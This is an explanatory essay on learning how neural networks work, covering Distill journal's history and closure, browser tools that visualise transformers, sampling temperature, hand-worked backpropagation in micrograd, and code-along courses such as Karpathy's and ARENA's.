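Two months earlier, the publishing executive Kent Anderson had questioned the journal's independence in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). He counted 26 authors across ten articles and found that 21 were Google employees. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson found no record of it as a separate legal entity, and Google owned its web address. He thought it "tempting to write off Distill as a corporate vanity journal".

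He also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors, which is misleading because he was counting bylines, and only three people held those 12. Olah had co-written six of the ten articles, Carter five and Satyanarayan one, which appeared before Satyanarayan became an editor. Still, the concern was fair, since Olah was a founding editor. Anderson's doubts about the prize were weaker, because it was legally separate from the journal and open to work published anywhere.

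The education writer Stephen Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously, so scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt.

### The editors' explanation in 2021

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite, and it did. The journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now lists its years of operation as 2016 to 2021. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement, "Distill Hiatus" (2021), for the editorial team.

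Distill's founders had expected that if a peer-reviewed journal published explanations and visualisations, academic institutions would count them as research and more people would make them. By 2021 the editors no longer believed this. Open-minded institutions seemed to respect a good article wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were unmoved even if it appeared in Distill. The editors also now thought the main bottleneck was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills each article required, rather than the lack of a place to publish.

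Readers saw little of the editors' work. For some early articles, the editors spent more than 50 hours redesigning diagrams, improving the writing and shaping the explanation. They came to think a journal was a poor way to offer this help. By the time authors submitted an article, its foundations were already set, and many did not realise how much work remained. Editors also had to support and champion authors whose articles they might later reject, which was difficult for both.

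Some authors offered co-authorship to editors who had contributed this much. It would have been a fair reward, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. It would also have increased the number of articles by editors, which critics already saw as a sign of corruption. Few people shared Distill's interests, so its editors were among the most likely to write for it, and the journal sometimes recruited editors from its authors. To avoid suspicion, the editors had decided against publishing several of their own articles, even though they thought readers would have valued them.

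Several volunteers burned out. The editors attributed this to conflicting goals, such as mentoring authors and rejecting them, and to standards they could not keep up. They had reduced the mentoring over the years, but each article still needed a lot of work, and reviews had become slower and more like those of an ordinary journal. The 2018 reform saved some hours but did not solve the problem, and it took away much of what made Distill worth running.

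The editors considered handing the journal to other people and decided against it. Much of its value came from what they called a "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they preferred to preserve that vision rather than dilute it with weaker editing. They also worried that Distill discouraged others from starting similar projects and gave them unrealistic expectations. Their arguments are reasonable, but closing Distill only helps a successor if someone has the time and money to start one, and judging by the editors' own diagnosis, few people seem to.

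### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read the published reviews and count how many articles had editors as authors. The 2018 editorial is also useful evidence, because the editors described the same overload three years before Distill stopped publishing. But the editors are the only source for the number of hours, the causes of the burnout and the claim that they held back their own articles. Nobody can verify their suspicion that for every critic there were many silent but happy readers.

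The claim about academic credit has the least evidence. The editors cite no survey of authors or hiring committees. Anderson's figures also suggest that Distill had hardly tested the claim by 2018, because if 21 of 26 authors worked at Google, few depended on a university to recognise their articles. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, expects similar platforms to attract mainly researchers outside academia unless academic incentives change.

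Omar Shehata had wanted for years to write an interactive article about JPEG image compression, but lacked the opportunity, support and incentive. He eventually wrote it for *The Parametric Press*, an annual digital magazine of interactive articles, and it attracted wide interest. The magazine also gave its authors editorial guidance, so it is unclear whether the venue or the guidance enabled him to write it.

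### Where the work went

The editors recommended that authors publish their own articles with Distill's free template. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already published *World Models* this way in 2018, on its own website. Authors could also submit to VISxAI, a workshop at the data visualisation conference IEEE VIS. The VISxAI organisers (2023) asked for "explorables" that explain how AI techniques work, and IEEE VIS lists the workshop's ninth edition for 2026.

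ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, has had a track for blog posts since 2022. In its call for submissions, ICLR cites Distill's 100 hours as the kind of standard it wants to avoid, and asks for ideas and clear writing instead of elaborate graphics. According to ICLR's *A more open process*, many of these simpler posts still needed technical reworking once they were on the website in 2022, so the organisers began asking authors to put their posts online before review.

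For students of interpretability, the most important continuation of Distill is the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its research as web articles. Pollock (2025) lists it beside Distill in a log of recommended reading. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues and the study of induction heads by Olsson and colleagues both appeared there. Anthropic pays the site's writers, so it does not depend on volunteers. But Distill was also a neutral venue for authors from different institutions, and its reviews were public. A company's own website doesn't necessarily provide either. Oderinwale concludes that Distill has no successor.

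### Why a figure takes so long

Oderinwale writes that each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer. One person can sometimes do all three jobs, as Olah did on his blog. Authors usually have to design and program each figure, often from scratch.

In 2011, Victor warned that explorable explanations would not catch on if they were difficult to make. He released Tangle, a small programming library for documents like his parks example, but called it far from a proper authoring tool. Ready-made tools also need maintenance. The founders of *The Parametric Press* used Idyll to produce a whole magazine issue, but it was designed for single interactive articles, and they had to write their own patches.

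Animated videos also require programming, and Sanderson makes his with his own library, manim. But a video plays the same way every time, so the animator can check every frame before publishing it. An interactive figure has to work whatever the reader does, and two sliders with 100 positions each have 10,000 combinations. In Goh's momentum figure, some combinations could make the steps so large that the optimization path leaves the screen, and the designer has to decide what readers should see then.

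An interactive article is a program that has to keep working as web browsers change, whereas a finished video should play for years. *The Parametric Press* therefore lets readers download an archived copy of each article that runs without the original website. Oderinwale suggests that authors could share the work by making figures that others can cite and embed in their own articles, so a good figure would only have to be made once.

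The effort is harder to justify if few readers use the interactive parts. Some Distill articles linked to notebooks of code that readers could run in a browser. By August 2018, about 6,000 people had opened them, around 3 percent of those articles' readers. The figure probably understates interest in simpler features, since running code is a bigger step than moving a slider. *The New York Times* has reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with its graphics, and suggested that designers move away from interactivity.

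### Interactive pages written by AI

AI systems can now write the code for an interactive page from a short description. *Evaluating Interactivity* (Wang, Wang and Wen, 2026) assessed 2,497 such pages on 127 computer science concepts.

The researchers described each page as a finite state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. A page on gradient descent might have the states "ready", "running" and "finished", with buttons to start and reset. A language model extracted this structure from the page's code, and the researchers compared it with a reference design written by experts or drafted by a language model for people to check. If the reference had five states and the page had four, the page scored 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 on the number of states. Structural comparisons like this made up 40 percent of the total score, similarity of meaning another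 40 percent, and an all-or-nothing check for an exact match the remaining 20 percent.

GPT-5 Mini had the highest overall score, 78.9 percent, but only about a third of its pages passed the exact-match check. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.5 points lower and still beat GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini often left out states or made the steps between them unclear, even when its pages worked.

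To test the scores, they had people with computer science training rate 166 of the pages. On an ordinary sample, the automatic scores correlated with the raters' judgements of interactivity at 0.73. On a sample chosen to include pages with misleading strengths, such as attractive graphics with little useful interaction, the correlation fell to 0.21, which was not statistically significant. The method is therefore least reliable for pages that look better than they are, and beginners would also find these hardest to recognise.

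Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the content was accurate or what anyone learned. A page on gradient descent could get the same score as a correct page with the same buttons and states even if it added the gradient to the parameters instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss at every step.

The six models were also far from the best available in 2026. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and two very small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Leading models would probably make better pages, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now.

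AI has greatly reduced the programming work, and a research group can now produce thousands of working pages for a single paper. But Distill's editors described spending their 50 hours on diagrams, writing and the way an article communicated its ideas. A capable model can help with these too, but someone has to decide which ideas deserve a figure and check that the figure calculates them correctly. Specialists who cannot program benefit most because they can do both, whereas beginners can rarely judge whether a chatbot's figure is right.

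Beginners can at least test a generated figure on a case they have worked out by hand. In the worked example for the digit network, one step of gradient descent moved the point from x = 1, y = 1 to x = 0.7, y = 0.9. If a generated figure of that example shows x = 1.3, y = 1.1, it has added the gradient instead of subtracting it. Once the figure passes a few such tests, the learner can ask the chatbot to change the cost function or add momentum. Changing the model itself is closer to what Victor had in mind than moving two sliders in a published article.

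## Browser tools that show a transformer running

A figure on gradient descent lets the reader change two or three numbers, but even a tiny transformer has tens of thousands. A page that shows a transformer running has to use a very small model or hide most of the numbers. Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization*, released in December 2023, uses a very small model. *Transformer Explainer*, made mainly at Georgia Tech, runs a real language model and hides most of it until the user clicks.

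### A model that sorts six letters

Bycroft's page is a 3D model of a transformer in which each cell represents one number. Blue cells are weights, and green cells are values the transformer computes from the input. Text beside the 3D model explains the operations in order. *LLM大模型可视化* reproduces this text with a Chinese translation.

The model's vocabulary is three tokens, A, B and C, and its only task is to sort six letters alphabetically. The walkthrough's input is CBABBC, and the answer is ABBBCC. Bycroft identifies the network in *Brendan Bycroft's Home Page & Projects* as a demonstration model from Karpathy's program minGPT.

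Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) gives its size as around 85,000 parameters. This is easy to check. Each token's vector has 48 numbers, and each of the three layers has three attention heads and 192 MLP neurons:

- Embeddings for 3 tokens and 11 positions: 14 × 48 = 672
- Attention: 3 × (4 × 48 × 48 + 192 biases) = 28,224
- MLP: 3 × (2 × 48 × 192 + 240 biases) = 56,016
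- Layer normalisation: 7 × 96 = 672
- Output matrix: 48 × 3 = 144
- Total: 85,728

The MLP layers have about two thirds of the parameters, as in GPT-3.

On the forum Hacker News, some readers praised the page as what they had been looking for, but others got stuck near the start. One asked "Why 48?" and thought they had missed something. The number is the designer's choice, and the copied text now describes it that way, so Bycroft may have added the explanation later. Another reader asked why the model should output "A" at the sixth position. Because of masking, the sixth letter's vector is the first that can draw on all six letters, so the answer can only start there. The other five letters of the answer follow one at a time.

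There are only 3⁶ = 729 possible inputs. Karpathy's training code sets aside about a quarter of them as a test, and the trained model sorted all of these correctly, so it did more than memorise its training examples. But the page doesn't explain how the model sorts. Bycroft writes in the walkthrough that it is hard to say exactly what each layer does, but suggests that lower layers might learn grammar and higher ones more abstract meaning. Readers can't check this suggestion on a network trained on only three letters.

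### One prompt in Transformer Explainer

Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on any text the user types. Cho, Kim and colleagues reported 125,000 users in *TRANSFORMER EXPLAINER* (2025) and over 490,000, from more than 200 countries, in *Transformer Explainer* (2026). These totals don't measure how many people worked through the tool.

The screen shows the model as a flow diagram in which coloured bands carry the token vectors from left to right. The width of a band is proportional to the length of the vector. With the prompt "Data visualization empowers users to", the user can follow these steps:

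1. **Embedding.** The model splits "empowers" into "em" and "powers", so the prompt has six tokens. The expanded view shows each token's number in the vocabulary and its position, and adds a position vector to the token's embedding. Both have 768 numbers.
2. **Attention.** The user picks one of 12 layers and one of 12 heads. The expanded view computes a 6 × 6 table of scores, scales them, masks 15 of the 36 cells and applies softmax. Hovering over a cell shows its value.
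3. **MLP layer.** The band widens from 768 numbers to 3,072 and narrows again.
4. **Remaining layers.** The other eleven layers repeat steps 2 and 3 with different parameters.
5. **Probabilities.** The last token's final vector gives a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The model turns these into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them.

The new token joins the prompt, and clicking "Generate" again repeats the process. The attention view also has a step for dropout, which sets random values to zero during training. Dropout has no effect when a trained model generates text, so users may see no change at that step.

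Some of the colours are only illustrative. Cho and colleagues describe the heat maps for vectors and weight matrices as condensed symbols that convey shape. The attention tables and probabilities show the model's actual values for the user's prompt.

### Temperature

The model divides every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At 2, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

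Cho and colleagues show the probabilities of five candidates for the next token at a low and a high temperature. The log of the ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.54 at the low temperature and 0.077 at the high one, so the high temperature must be twenty times the low one. The middle column below is calculated from the first.

| Next token | Low temperature | Twice as high | Twenty times as high |
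|---|---|---|---|
| visualize | 73.3% | 47.4% | 22.3% |
| create | 15.7% | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| see | 6.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| make | 2.3% | 8.4% | 18.7% |
| easily | 2.2% | 8.2% | 18.7% |

The order of the candidates is the same in every column. Temperature only changes how often the random draw picks something other than the most likely candidate. It doesn't change the logits the network computed or add words the network didn't score. At the highest setting here, the five candidates are almost equally likely.

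Cho and colleagues built the slider partly to correct the common description of temperature as a "creativity" setting. One participant in their trial still praised the tool for showing "how much creativity I want it to have". The word is understandable, since raising the temperature makes the text more varied, but raising it also makes the model more likely to name the wrong city when asked for the capital of France.

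A high temperature is even riskier when the model can sample any of its 50,257 tokens. Suppose one sensible token has a logit of 10 and 50,000 unsuitable ones each have a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, the sensible token has a probability of e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 50,000), or about 31 percent. That probability rises to over 99.9 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.3 percent at 2.

Two other controls reduce this problem by removing unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. In the example with 50,000 unsuitable tokens, keeping three raises the sensible token's probability at a temperature of 2 from 0.3 percent to about 99 percent. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If the five candidates in the table were the whole vocabulary, a top-p of 0.4 would keep only "visualize" at the low temperature. At the high temperature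 it would keep "visualize" and "create", because "visualize" has a probability of only 22.3 percent. The three controls are easy to confuse, and moving one slider at a time helps show what each does.

### What the designs cost

Transformer Explainer lets users type anything, but it runs GPT-2 because users have to download the model, so it must be small. Willison, in *Perplexity*, describes an earlier browser tool by Linus Lee that loaded a 120 MB version of GPT-2, which is about one byte per parameter if it was the small model. At that rate GPT-3 would take 175 GB. Cho and colleagues split the model into pieces that download in parallel and store it in the browser for later visits. For people with slow connections, they supply five example prompts with precalculated results. They still consider running much larger models in a browser technically challenging.

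Bycroft instead used a model with 85,000 parameters and a fixed prompt, which let him display every number and explain every operation. His page also draws GPT-2 and GPT-3 to scale for comparison, but without working weights. Cho and colleagues object that the page takes no text from the user and presents the mathematics all at once, which might overwhelm beginners. Comments on Hacker News partly support this, though they came from people who chose to post. Learners who have already watched a video on attention will probably find the detail useful.

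Cho and colleagues simplified two other parts of the transformer for beginners, on the advice of instructors. The diagram shows layer normalisation as a dot and a residual connection as a line, and hovering over either shows a short explanation.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each number by learned parameters. For (1, 3, 5, 7), the average is 4 and the standard deviation about 2.24, so the result before the learned step is (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). The vector (2, 6, 10, 14) gives the same result, so the next layer receives the same input for both. Bycroft works through layer normalisation step by step, while a user of Transformer Explainer could easily miss it.

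Drawing the residual connection as a thin line is a bigger drawback for someone who wants to study interpretability. In a flow diagram, the wide bands entering and leaving a layer can make it look as if the layer replaces the token's vector instead of adding to it. Studying the thin line first would help anyone moving on to Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper.

Transformer Explainer is weakest on the MLP layer. A pop-up animates the multiplication that widens the vector, but the layer has no expanded view like those for embeddings, attention and probabilities. In GPT-2 small, the MLP layers have about 57 million parameters and the attention layers about 28 million, so users learn little about the larger part. Cho and colleagues list improving this as future work. A newer tool, LLM-Visualized, displays GPT-2 small in 3D with activations from a real run, according to AInauten's *Show HN*.

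### Tools that show training

Both transformer tools load a model that is already trained, while TensorFlow Playground, which Google released in 2016, trains a small network in the browser. The user picks a data set of points on a plane, sets the number of layers and neurons, presses play and watches the boundary between the two classes form as the loss falls. If the user leaves out the non-linear activation function, the boundary stays straight.

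*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) animates how a small network's weights change within a training step, which the Playground doesn't show. Green pulses show activations moving forwards, red pulses show the error moving back, and each weight changes when the red pulse reaches its neuron. Users can load their own data and read the formula for every neuron.

The animation's timing could mislead people, because it seems to show each weight being updated before the error passes back through it. In ordinary backpropagation, the computer finds all the gradients with the old weights before updating any of them. For example, a network might multiply its input by 2 and then by 3. With an input of 1, a target of 5 and half the squared error as the loss, the output is 6 and the error is 1. The gradient is 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second, so a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights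 to 1.7 and 2.8. Updating the second weight first would send the error back through 2.8 instead of 3 and change the first weight to 1.72.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh had 31 graduate students rate the usability of seven tools on a scale from 0 to 100. NeuroViz scored 81 and TensorFlow Playground 78, a difference that was not significant, while LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer both scored 67. The students had all studied neural networks already, spent five to seven minutes with each tool and rated only its usability, so the scores don't measure learning. The two transformer tools' lower scores may also not be comparable with the others. According to the paper's procedure, everyone used all seven tools in one session, but according to its limitations section, these two were evaluated in a separate phase.

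### What a learner can check

Unlike a video, Transformer Explainer lets a user test the claim that later tokens don't affect earlier ones. The user can type "The sky is", note the attention weights in one head, and then add "blue". The table gains a row and a column, but the weights for the first three tokens stay the same.

Some claims from the 3Blue1Brown videos and from research can be tested in the same way:

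- Typing Sanderson's sentence about the fluffy blue creature and going through the 144 heads shows whether any of them link "creature" to its adjectives, and how many do something else.
- If many heads give most of their weight to the first token, they may be attention sinks like those Barbero and colleagues found in larger models.
- A list of unrelated words typed twice should reveal any heads that attend the way induction heads do.

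The last test covers only the attention half of Olsson and colleagues' definition. The tool does not let users remove a head to see whether the prediction changes.

In Bycroft's model, users can recompute a cell by multiplying a row of weights by a column of inputs and adding the bias, then compare the result with the number on the screen. If they transposed a matrix or read the attention table the wrong way round, the numbers won't match.

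Neither tool can show why the weights have the values they do. A user could check all 85,728 parameters of the letter-sorting model and know exactly how it computes its answer without learning why the 40th weight in some row is negative. The task alone doesn't determine the weights, because shuffling the 192 neurons of an MLP layer, along with their weights and biases, rearranges the matrix without changing the model's behavior. The values depend on the random starting point, the training examples and every step of gradient descent.

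Karpathy's code trains the sorting model in 2,000 steps, which takes about a minute on a laptop. In his published run, the loss starts at 1.06, close to the 1.10 (ln 3) that comes from guessing evenly among three letters. It falls to 0.15 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after 1,900. A reader can run the code twice with different random starting values and compare the two sets of weights.

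## Courses in which the learner codes a network from scratch

In a code-along course, learners write the program themselves instead of running someone else's. Karpathy's "Neural Networks: Zero to Hero" begins with single additions and multiplications and works up to a small GPT. Learners who want to go into interpretability can then fill in Nanda's GPT-2 notebook or work through the opening chapters of ARENA's curriculum, which is free online.

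### Karpathy's course and his short programs

Karpathy, in *Zero to Hero*, asks for solid Python and introductory mathematics. The eight videos run for 14 hours and 32 minutes:

1. The first (2 h 25 min) builds micrograd, a program that computes gradients, and trains a small network with it.
2. The next five (7 h 58 min) build makemore, a language model that works on single characters. It starts as a bigram model, which predicts each character from the one before it, and becomes a deeper network. In one of these videos, learners calculate all the gradients by hand, without PyTorch's automatic ones.
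3. The seventh (1 h 56 min) builds a GPT.
4. The eighth (2 h 13 min) builds a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Karpathy has also published complete language models as short programs that learners can read, run and change. One of them, nanoGPT, has about 600 lines (Willison, 2023, *nanoGPT*). nanochat, released in October 2025, has around 8,000 lines and covers everything from the tokenizer to a web page for chatting. Karpathy described it as the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy (Goldman, 2025, *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*). According to Willison, in *nanochat*, the $100 pays for four hours on eight rented graphics processors, at about $24 an hour in total, and training for twelve hours, at about $288, produces a model slightly better than GPT-2.

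*microgpt* (Karpathy, February 2026) presents 200 lines of plain Python that train a GPT and generate text with it, without PyTorch or any other library. Karpathy writes that "Everything else is just efficiency." The file includes a gradient engine like micrograd, so the first video is good preparation for reading it.

### Backpropagation in micrograd

The engine in *micrograd* is about 100 lines of code, and the network library on top of it is about 50. The engine works on single numbers and breaks each neuron into individual additions and multiplications. Each number is an object that stores its value, its gradient (initially 0) and the numbers that produced it.

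Boston University's *NN II*, a lecture that rebuilds micrograd, uses a small example with the inputs a = 4, b = −3, c = 8 and f = 2. The forward pass calculates the result:

- d = a × b = −12
- e = d + c = −4
- L = e × f = −8

L stands in for the loss. The backward pass starts at L, whose gradient with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the inputs. It needs two rules. An addition passes the output's gradient unchanged to both inputs, and a multiplication passes each input the output's gradient times the other input's value.

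| Number | Value | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | −8 | start | 1 |
| e | −4 | f × 1 | 2 |
| f | 2 | e × 1 | −4 |
| d | −12 | passed on from e | 2 |
| c | 8 | passed on from e | 2 |
| a | 4 | b × 2 | −6 |
| b | −3 | a × 2 | 8 |

The learner can check any row by nudging a value and recomputing L. Raising b from −3 to −2 changes L from −8 to 0, a rise of 8. Jones fitted the house prices by nudging this way, whereas the backward pass gets every gradient at once by reusing the values from the forward pass.

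The Boston University course then moves each input against its gradient with a step size of 0.01. The inputs become 4.06, −3.08, 7.98 and 2.04, and L falls to about −9.23. The fall estimated from the gradients is 0.01 × (36 + 64 + 4 + 16) = 1.2, which would bring L to −9.2. The results differ slightly because the gradients change as the inputs move.

### A value that is used twice

The example above uses every number once. If b = a + a, then a should have a gradient of 2, because raising a by 1 raises b by 2. A program that overwrites the first contribution with the second gives a gradient of 1. micrograd therefore adds each contribution to the existing gradient, using Python's `+=` instead of `=`.

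Boston University's second case has a = −2, b = 3, d = a × b = −6, e = a + b = 1 and f = d × e = −6. The gradient of f is 1 with respect to d and −6 with respect to e. So a receives 3 × 1 = 3 through d and 1 × (−6) = −6 through e, which add up to −3. Differentiating f = a²b + ab² with respect to a gives the same result, 2ab + b² = −12 + 9 = −3.

A program that overwrites the gradient would store either 3 or −6, depending on whether it handles d or e last. The 3 has the wrong sign, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 would move a to −2.03 and raise f to about −5.91, whereas the correct gradient would lower f to about −6.09.

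These are normal in a neural network, though Boston University describes them as special cases. Each neuron's activation goes to every neuron in the next layer, and a transformer's residual connection sends a token's vector both into a layer and past it. A learner who tests the program only on the first example will get seven correct gradients and miss the bug.

Adding up gradients can also cause a second bug. If the program doesn't reset them to zero before every training step, it adds the new gradients to the old ones. This is equivalent to using the momentum formula in Goh's Distill article with β = 1, at which the oscillations on a bowl-shaped cost never die down. The bug can look like an improvement at first. On the cost 1.5x² + 0.5y², starting from x = 1, y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the faulty program reaches a cost of 0.31 after two steps, while the correct one reaches 0.69.

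An animation of backpropagation can show gradients flowing backwards, but viewers never have to decide where to store a gradient, when to reset it, or what to do when two arrive at the same place. Sanderson's lesson on the calculus of backpropagation explains that a neuron affects the cost along several paths and that their contributions add up, but a viewer can accept this without knowing how to program it. Someone writing the program has to work that out, although they may not notice a mistake, because a program that overwrites gradients instead of adding them, or fails to reset them, still runs.

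Learners can test a homemade engine by checking that its gradients match PyTorch's when both use identical values. A Boston University lecture gives both systems the same single neuron and lists its gradients in PyTorch. One weight has a gradient of 0 because its input is 0, which is also why the weights for always-black corner pixels in the digit network never moved. The lecture then trains a 41-parameter network in both systems for 100 steps on four examples, ending with a loss of 0.007 in the homemade version and 0.065 in PyTorch. Because the two networks started from different random weights, this difference doesn't test the engine and isn't evidence of a mistake in either system.

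*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes how Karpathy simplified the engine for microgpt. In micrograd, every operation has its own function for passing gradients back, with its own `+=`. In microgpt's final version, each number stores the factors for its inputs, so d in the first example would store −3 and 4. One general rule can then handle every operation, so the programmer has to get the accumulation right in only one place.

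### Nanda's GPT-2 notebook and its tests

Copying a working GPT from a video is much easier than writing one, so Nanda's video tutorials come with a template notebook as an exercise. Learners fill in the missing code, with "no copying and pasting!", and automatic tests check whether it works. Nanda and Smith include GPT-2 in their checklist of prerequisites and recommend the notebook.

*Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, one learner's version of the project, uses Nanda's model as its reference and has two kinds of test. The first feeds random numbers to a layer and prints the shape of the output. The second loads GPT-2's real parameters into the learner's layer, runs both that layer and the reference on activations from the text "I live in France, and I speak", and prints the percentage of output numbers that agree within a small tolerance. The text has nine tokens, including a start marker, and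 each token has 768 numbers, so the test compares 6,912 numbers for a whole layer. The learner's layer normalisation had a 100 percent match with the reference.

The second test finds mistakes that the first cannot. If the learner forgets the mask in the first attention layer, the output has the right shape, but every token except the last now uses information from later tokens. The last token could already use the whole text, so its values are still correct, and the test should report a match of about one ninth, or 11 percent. A learner who understands masking can work out the cause from that figure.

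A match of 100 percent still allows small differences. For example, dividing by 767 instead of 768 when computing the variance in layer normalisation changes the rescaled numbers by about 0.07 percent. The test allows differences of about 0.1 percent, so most or all of these numbers would pass.

Nanda and Smith say that someone who can complete the notebook basically fully understands the transformer architecture. This seems fair if the learner wrote the code themselves. But a trained model and an untrained one have the same architecture, so a learner can reproduce every calculation in GPT-2 without finding out that some heads are induction heads, or that single neurons rarely have one clean meaning.

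### ARENA's opening chapters

O'Rourke and McDougall, who reported on the second ARENA course, trace its curriculum to Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and to the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They also used feedback from the first course. Like Redwood's bootcamp, ARENA relies on exercises more than reading, and participants program in pairs with teaching assistants nearby.

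*I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists the course's current contents. Chapter 0 has six sets of exercises, covering PyTorch basics, ray tracing (computing an image from rays of light), image networks, optimisation, generative models and a gradient engine that the learner builds. In Chapter 1, the learner first writes a transformer from scratch. The second set covers induction heads and the QK and OV circuits of attention heads, so the learner examines trained weights almost as soon as the transformer works. Later sets cover topics including linear probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders.

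Feedback on the second course partly supports the from-scratch approach. Participants who had wanted to learn about training at scale or reinforcement learning from human feedback felt they had learned only a little. They would have preferred to build more from first principles, because ready-made libraries hid the details they needed. The median rating for how well the material was structured was 9 out of 10 for the transformer chapter, 5 for training at scale and 6 for reinforcement learning. O'Rourke and McDougall attribute much of the drop to less testing of the later chapters, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of coding from scratch.

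### What participants could do afterwards

At the end of the second course, 14 participants strongly agreed and two agreed that they had gained practical skills for their ideal job. Their final projects are better evidence of those skills. One group studied how a maze-solving network had learned the wrong goal, and others traced how information moves through a language model or probed GPT-2 XL's activations for truthfulness. O'Rourke and McDougall still wanted measures other than self-reports, including a standard way to judge how deeply each project group understood its subject.

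ARENA reports that the 27 participants in its sixth course, in autumn 2025, rated their enjoyment 8.9 out of 10 on average, and the 29 in its seventh, in early 2026, rated it 9.7. It also reports that after the eighth course, participants agreed at an average of 8.6 out of 10 that they were in a stronger position to contribute to technical AI safety because of the course, and six had confirmed full-time jobs in the field.

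Job counts can overstate the bootcamp's effect. Eight participants in the fifth course had confirmed offers at the end, but ARENA notes that most of them already had those offers when they arrived. The organisers also select participants carefully, and finding high-quality participants is the first of ARENA's four criteria for success, so many participants would probably have gone into research without the bootcamp.

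A better test would give the same programming and interpretability tasks to participants and to applicants who narrowly missed a place. ARENA could also follow people who study alone. It published its material for self-study because it had far more good applicants than places, and more than 300 people had joined an online group for self-study by the time of O'Rourke and McDougall's report.

### What it costs in hours

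| Material | Time | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown, chapters 1 to 6 | about 2 hours | MAIA |
| Karpathy's micrograd video | about 150 minutes | MAIA |
| All eight Zero to Hero videos | 14.5 hours | running time |
| ARENA chapter 0 and the transformer exercise | 11.7 hours | one learner's log |
| All the ARENA material the same learner tried | 42.7 hours | one learner's log |
| ARENA's second course in person | at least 240 hours | O'Rourke and McDougall |

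MAIA's 150 minutes for the micrograd video and the 14.5-hour running time of the whole series don't include time spent pausing to type, so coding along with Karpathy will take considerably longer.

*ARENA learning experience* is one learner's log of 42.7 hours of study, including 26 on reinforcement learning and training at scale, which a newcomer to interpretability can leave for later. Chapter 0 took 8.7 hours, the transformer exercise took 3, and the introduction to interpretability took 5. The learner already knew some reinforcement learning and skipped ray tracing, three parts of the backpropagation exercise and some of the interpretability exercises, so a beginner who completes everything should expect to take much longer.

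### Copying, tensor shapes and code assistants

In a code-along course, a learner who copies the teacher's code exactly ends up with a working network whether or not they understood it. Thomas (2026) took precautions against this in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b*. After building a language model with the help of a book, he built another from his notes alone. He also switched from PyTorch to another library, JAX, so that he couldn't reproduce remembered lines. Before writing the transformer, he tested his training program on a trivial model that only had to repeat its input. A failure there would have meant that the fault lay outside the transformer.

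The other common complaint is the time spent on tensor shapes, the dimensions of the arrays in which PyTorch stores numbers. Kaieda could follow the mathematics in ARENA but got stuck mostly because it was hard to picture how the code rearranged the dimensions.

GPT-2 small illustrates the difficulty of getting array shapes right. For one text of nine tokens, the queries and keys of a layer each have shape 1 × 9 × 12 × 64 (texts, tokens, heads, numbers per query or key). The attention scores should have shape 1 × 12 × 9 × 9, a table of tokens against tokens for each head. Multiplying the queries and keys directly as matrices gives 1 × 9 × 12 × 12 instead. PyTorch raises no error, but the result compares heads with heads for each token, which is meaningless. The mistake becomes apparent only when the program tries to apply a 9 × 9 mask.

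Learners who correct a tensor shape error in their attention code have understood that heads work separately and that each compares tokens with one another. *Understand Transformers through Tensor Shapes* uses the shapes to explain the whole architecture. Time spent on shape errors is therefore partly useful, unlike time spent on installation problems. Kaieda found that two packages for the sparse autoencoder exercises were missing after a manual installation, and recommends that beginners use ARENA's ready-made notebooks in the browser.

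Code assistants shorten both kinds of delay, but they can also do the exercise for the learner. Karpathy's GPT video already used GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, to help write the GPT. In his 2025 guide, Nanda recommended chatbots for filling gaps in a beginner's knowledge. Kaieda wrote in August 2026 that working through ARENA with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, suited them best. Claude Code answered questions when ARENA's hints didn't explain why a solution was correct, and it helped set up further experiments, including one that removed an attention head from GPT-2 to see whether the model still worked.

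Used like this, the assistant resembles the teaching assistants at the bootcamp. But Kaieda's article is one person's account and includes no test of what Kaieda can write alone. It is evidence that a motivated learner can get further with an assistant, though it doesn't show how much the learner remembers afterwards.

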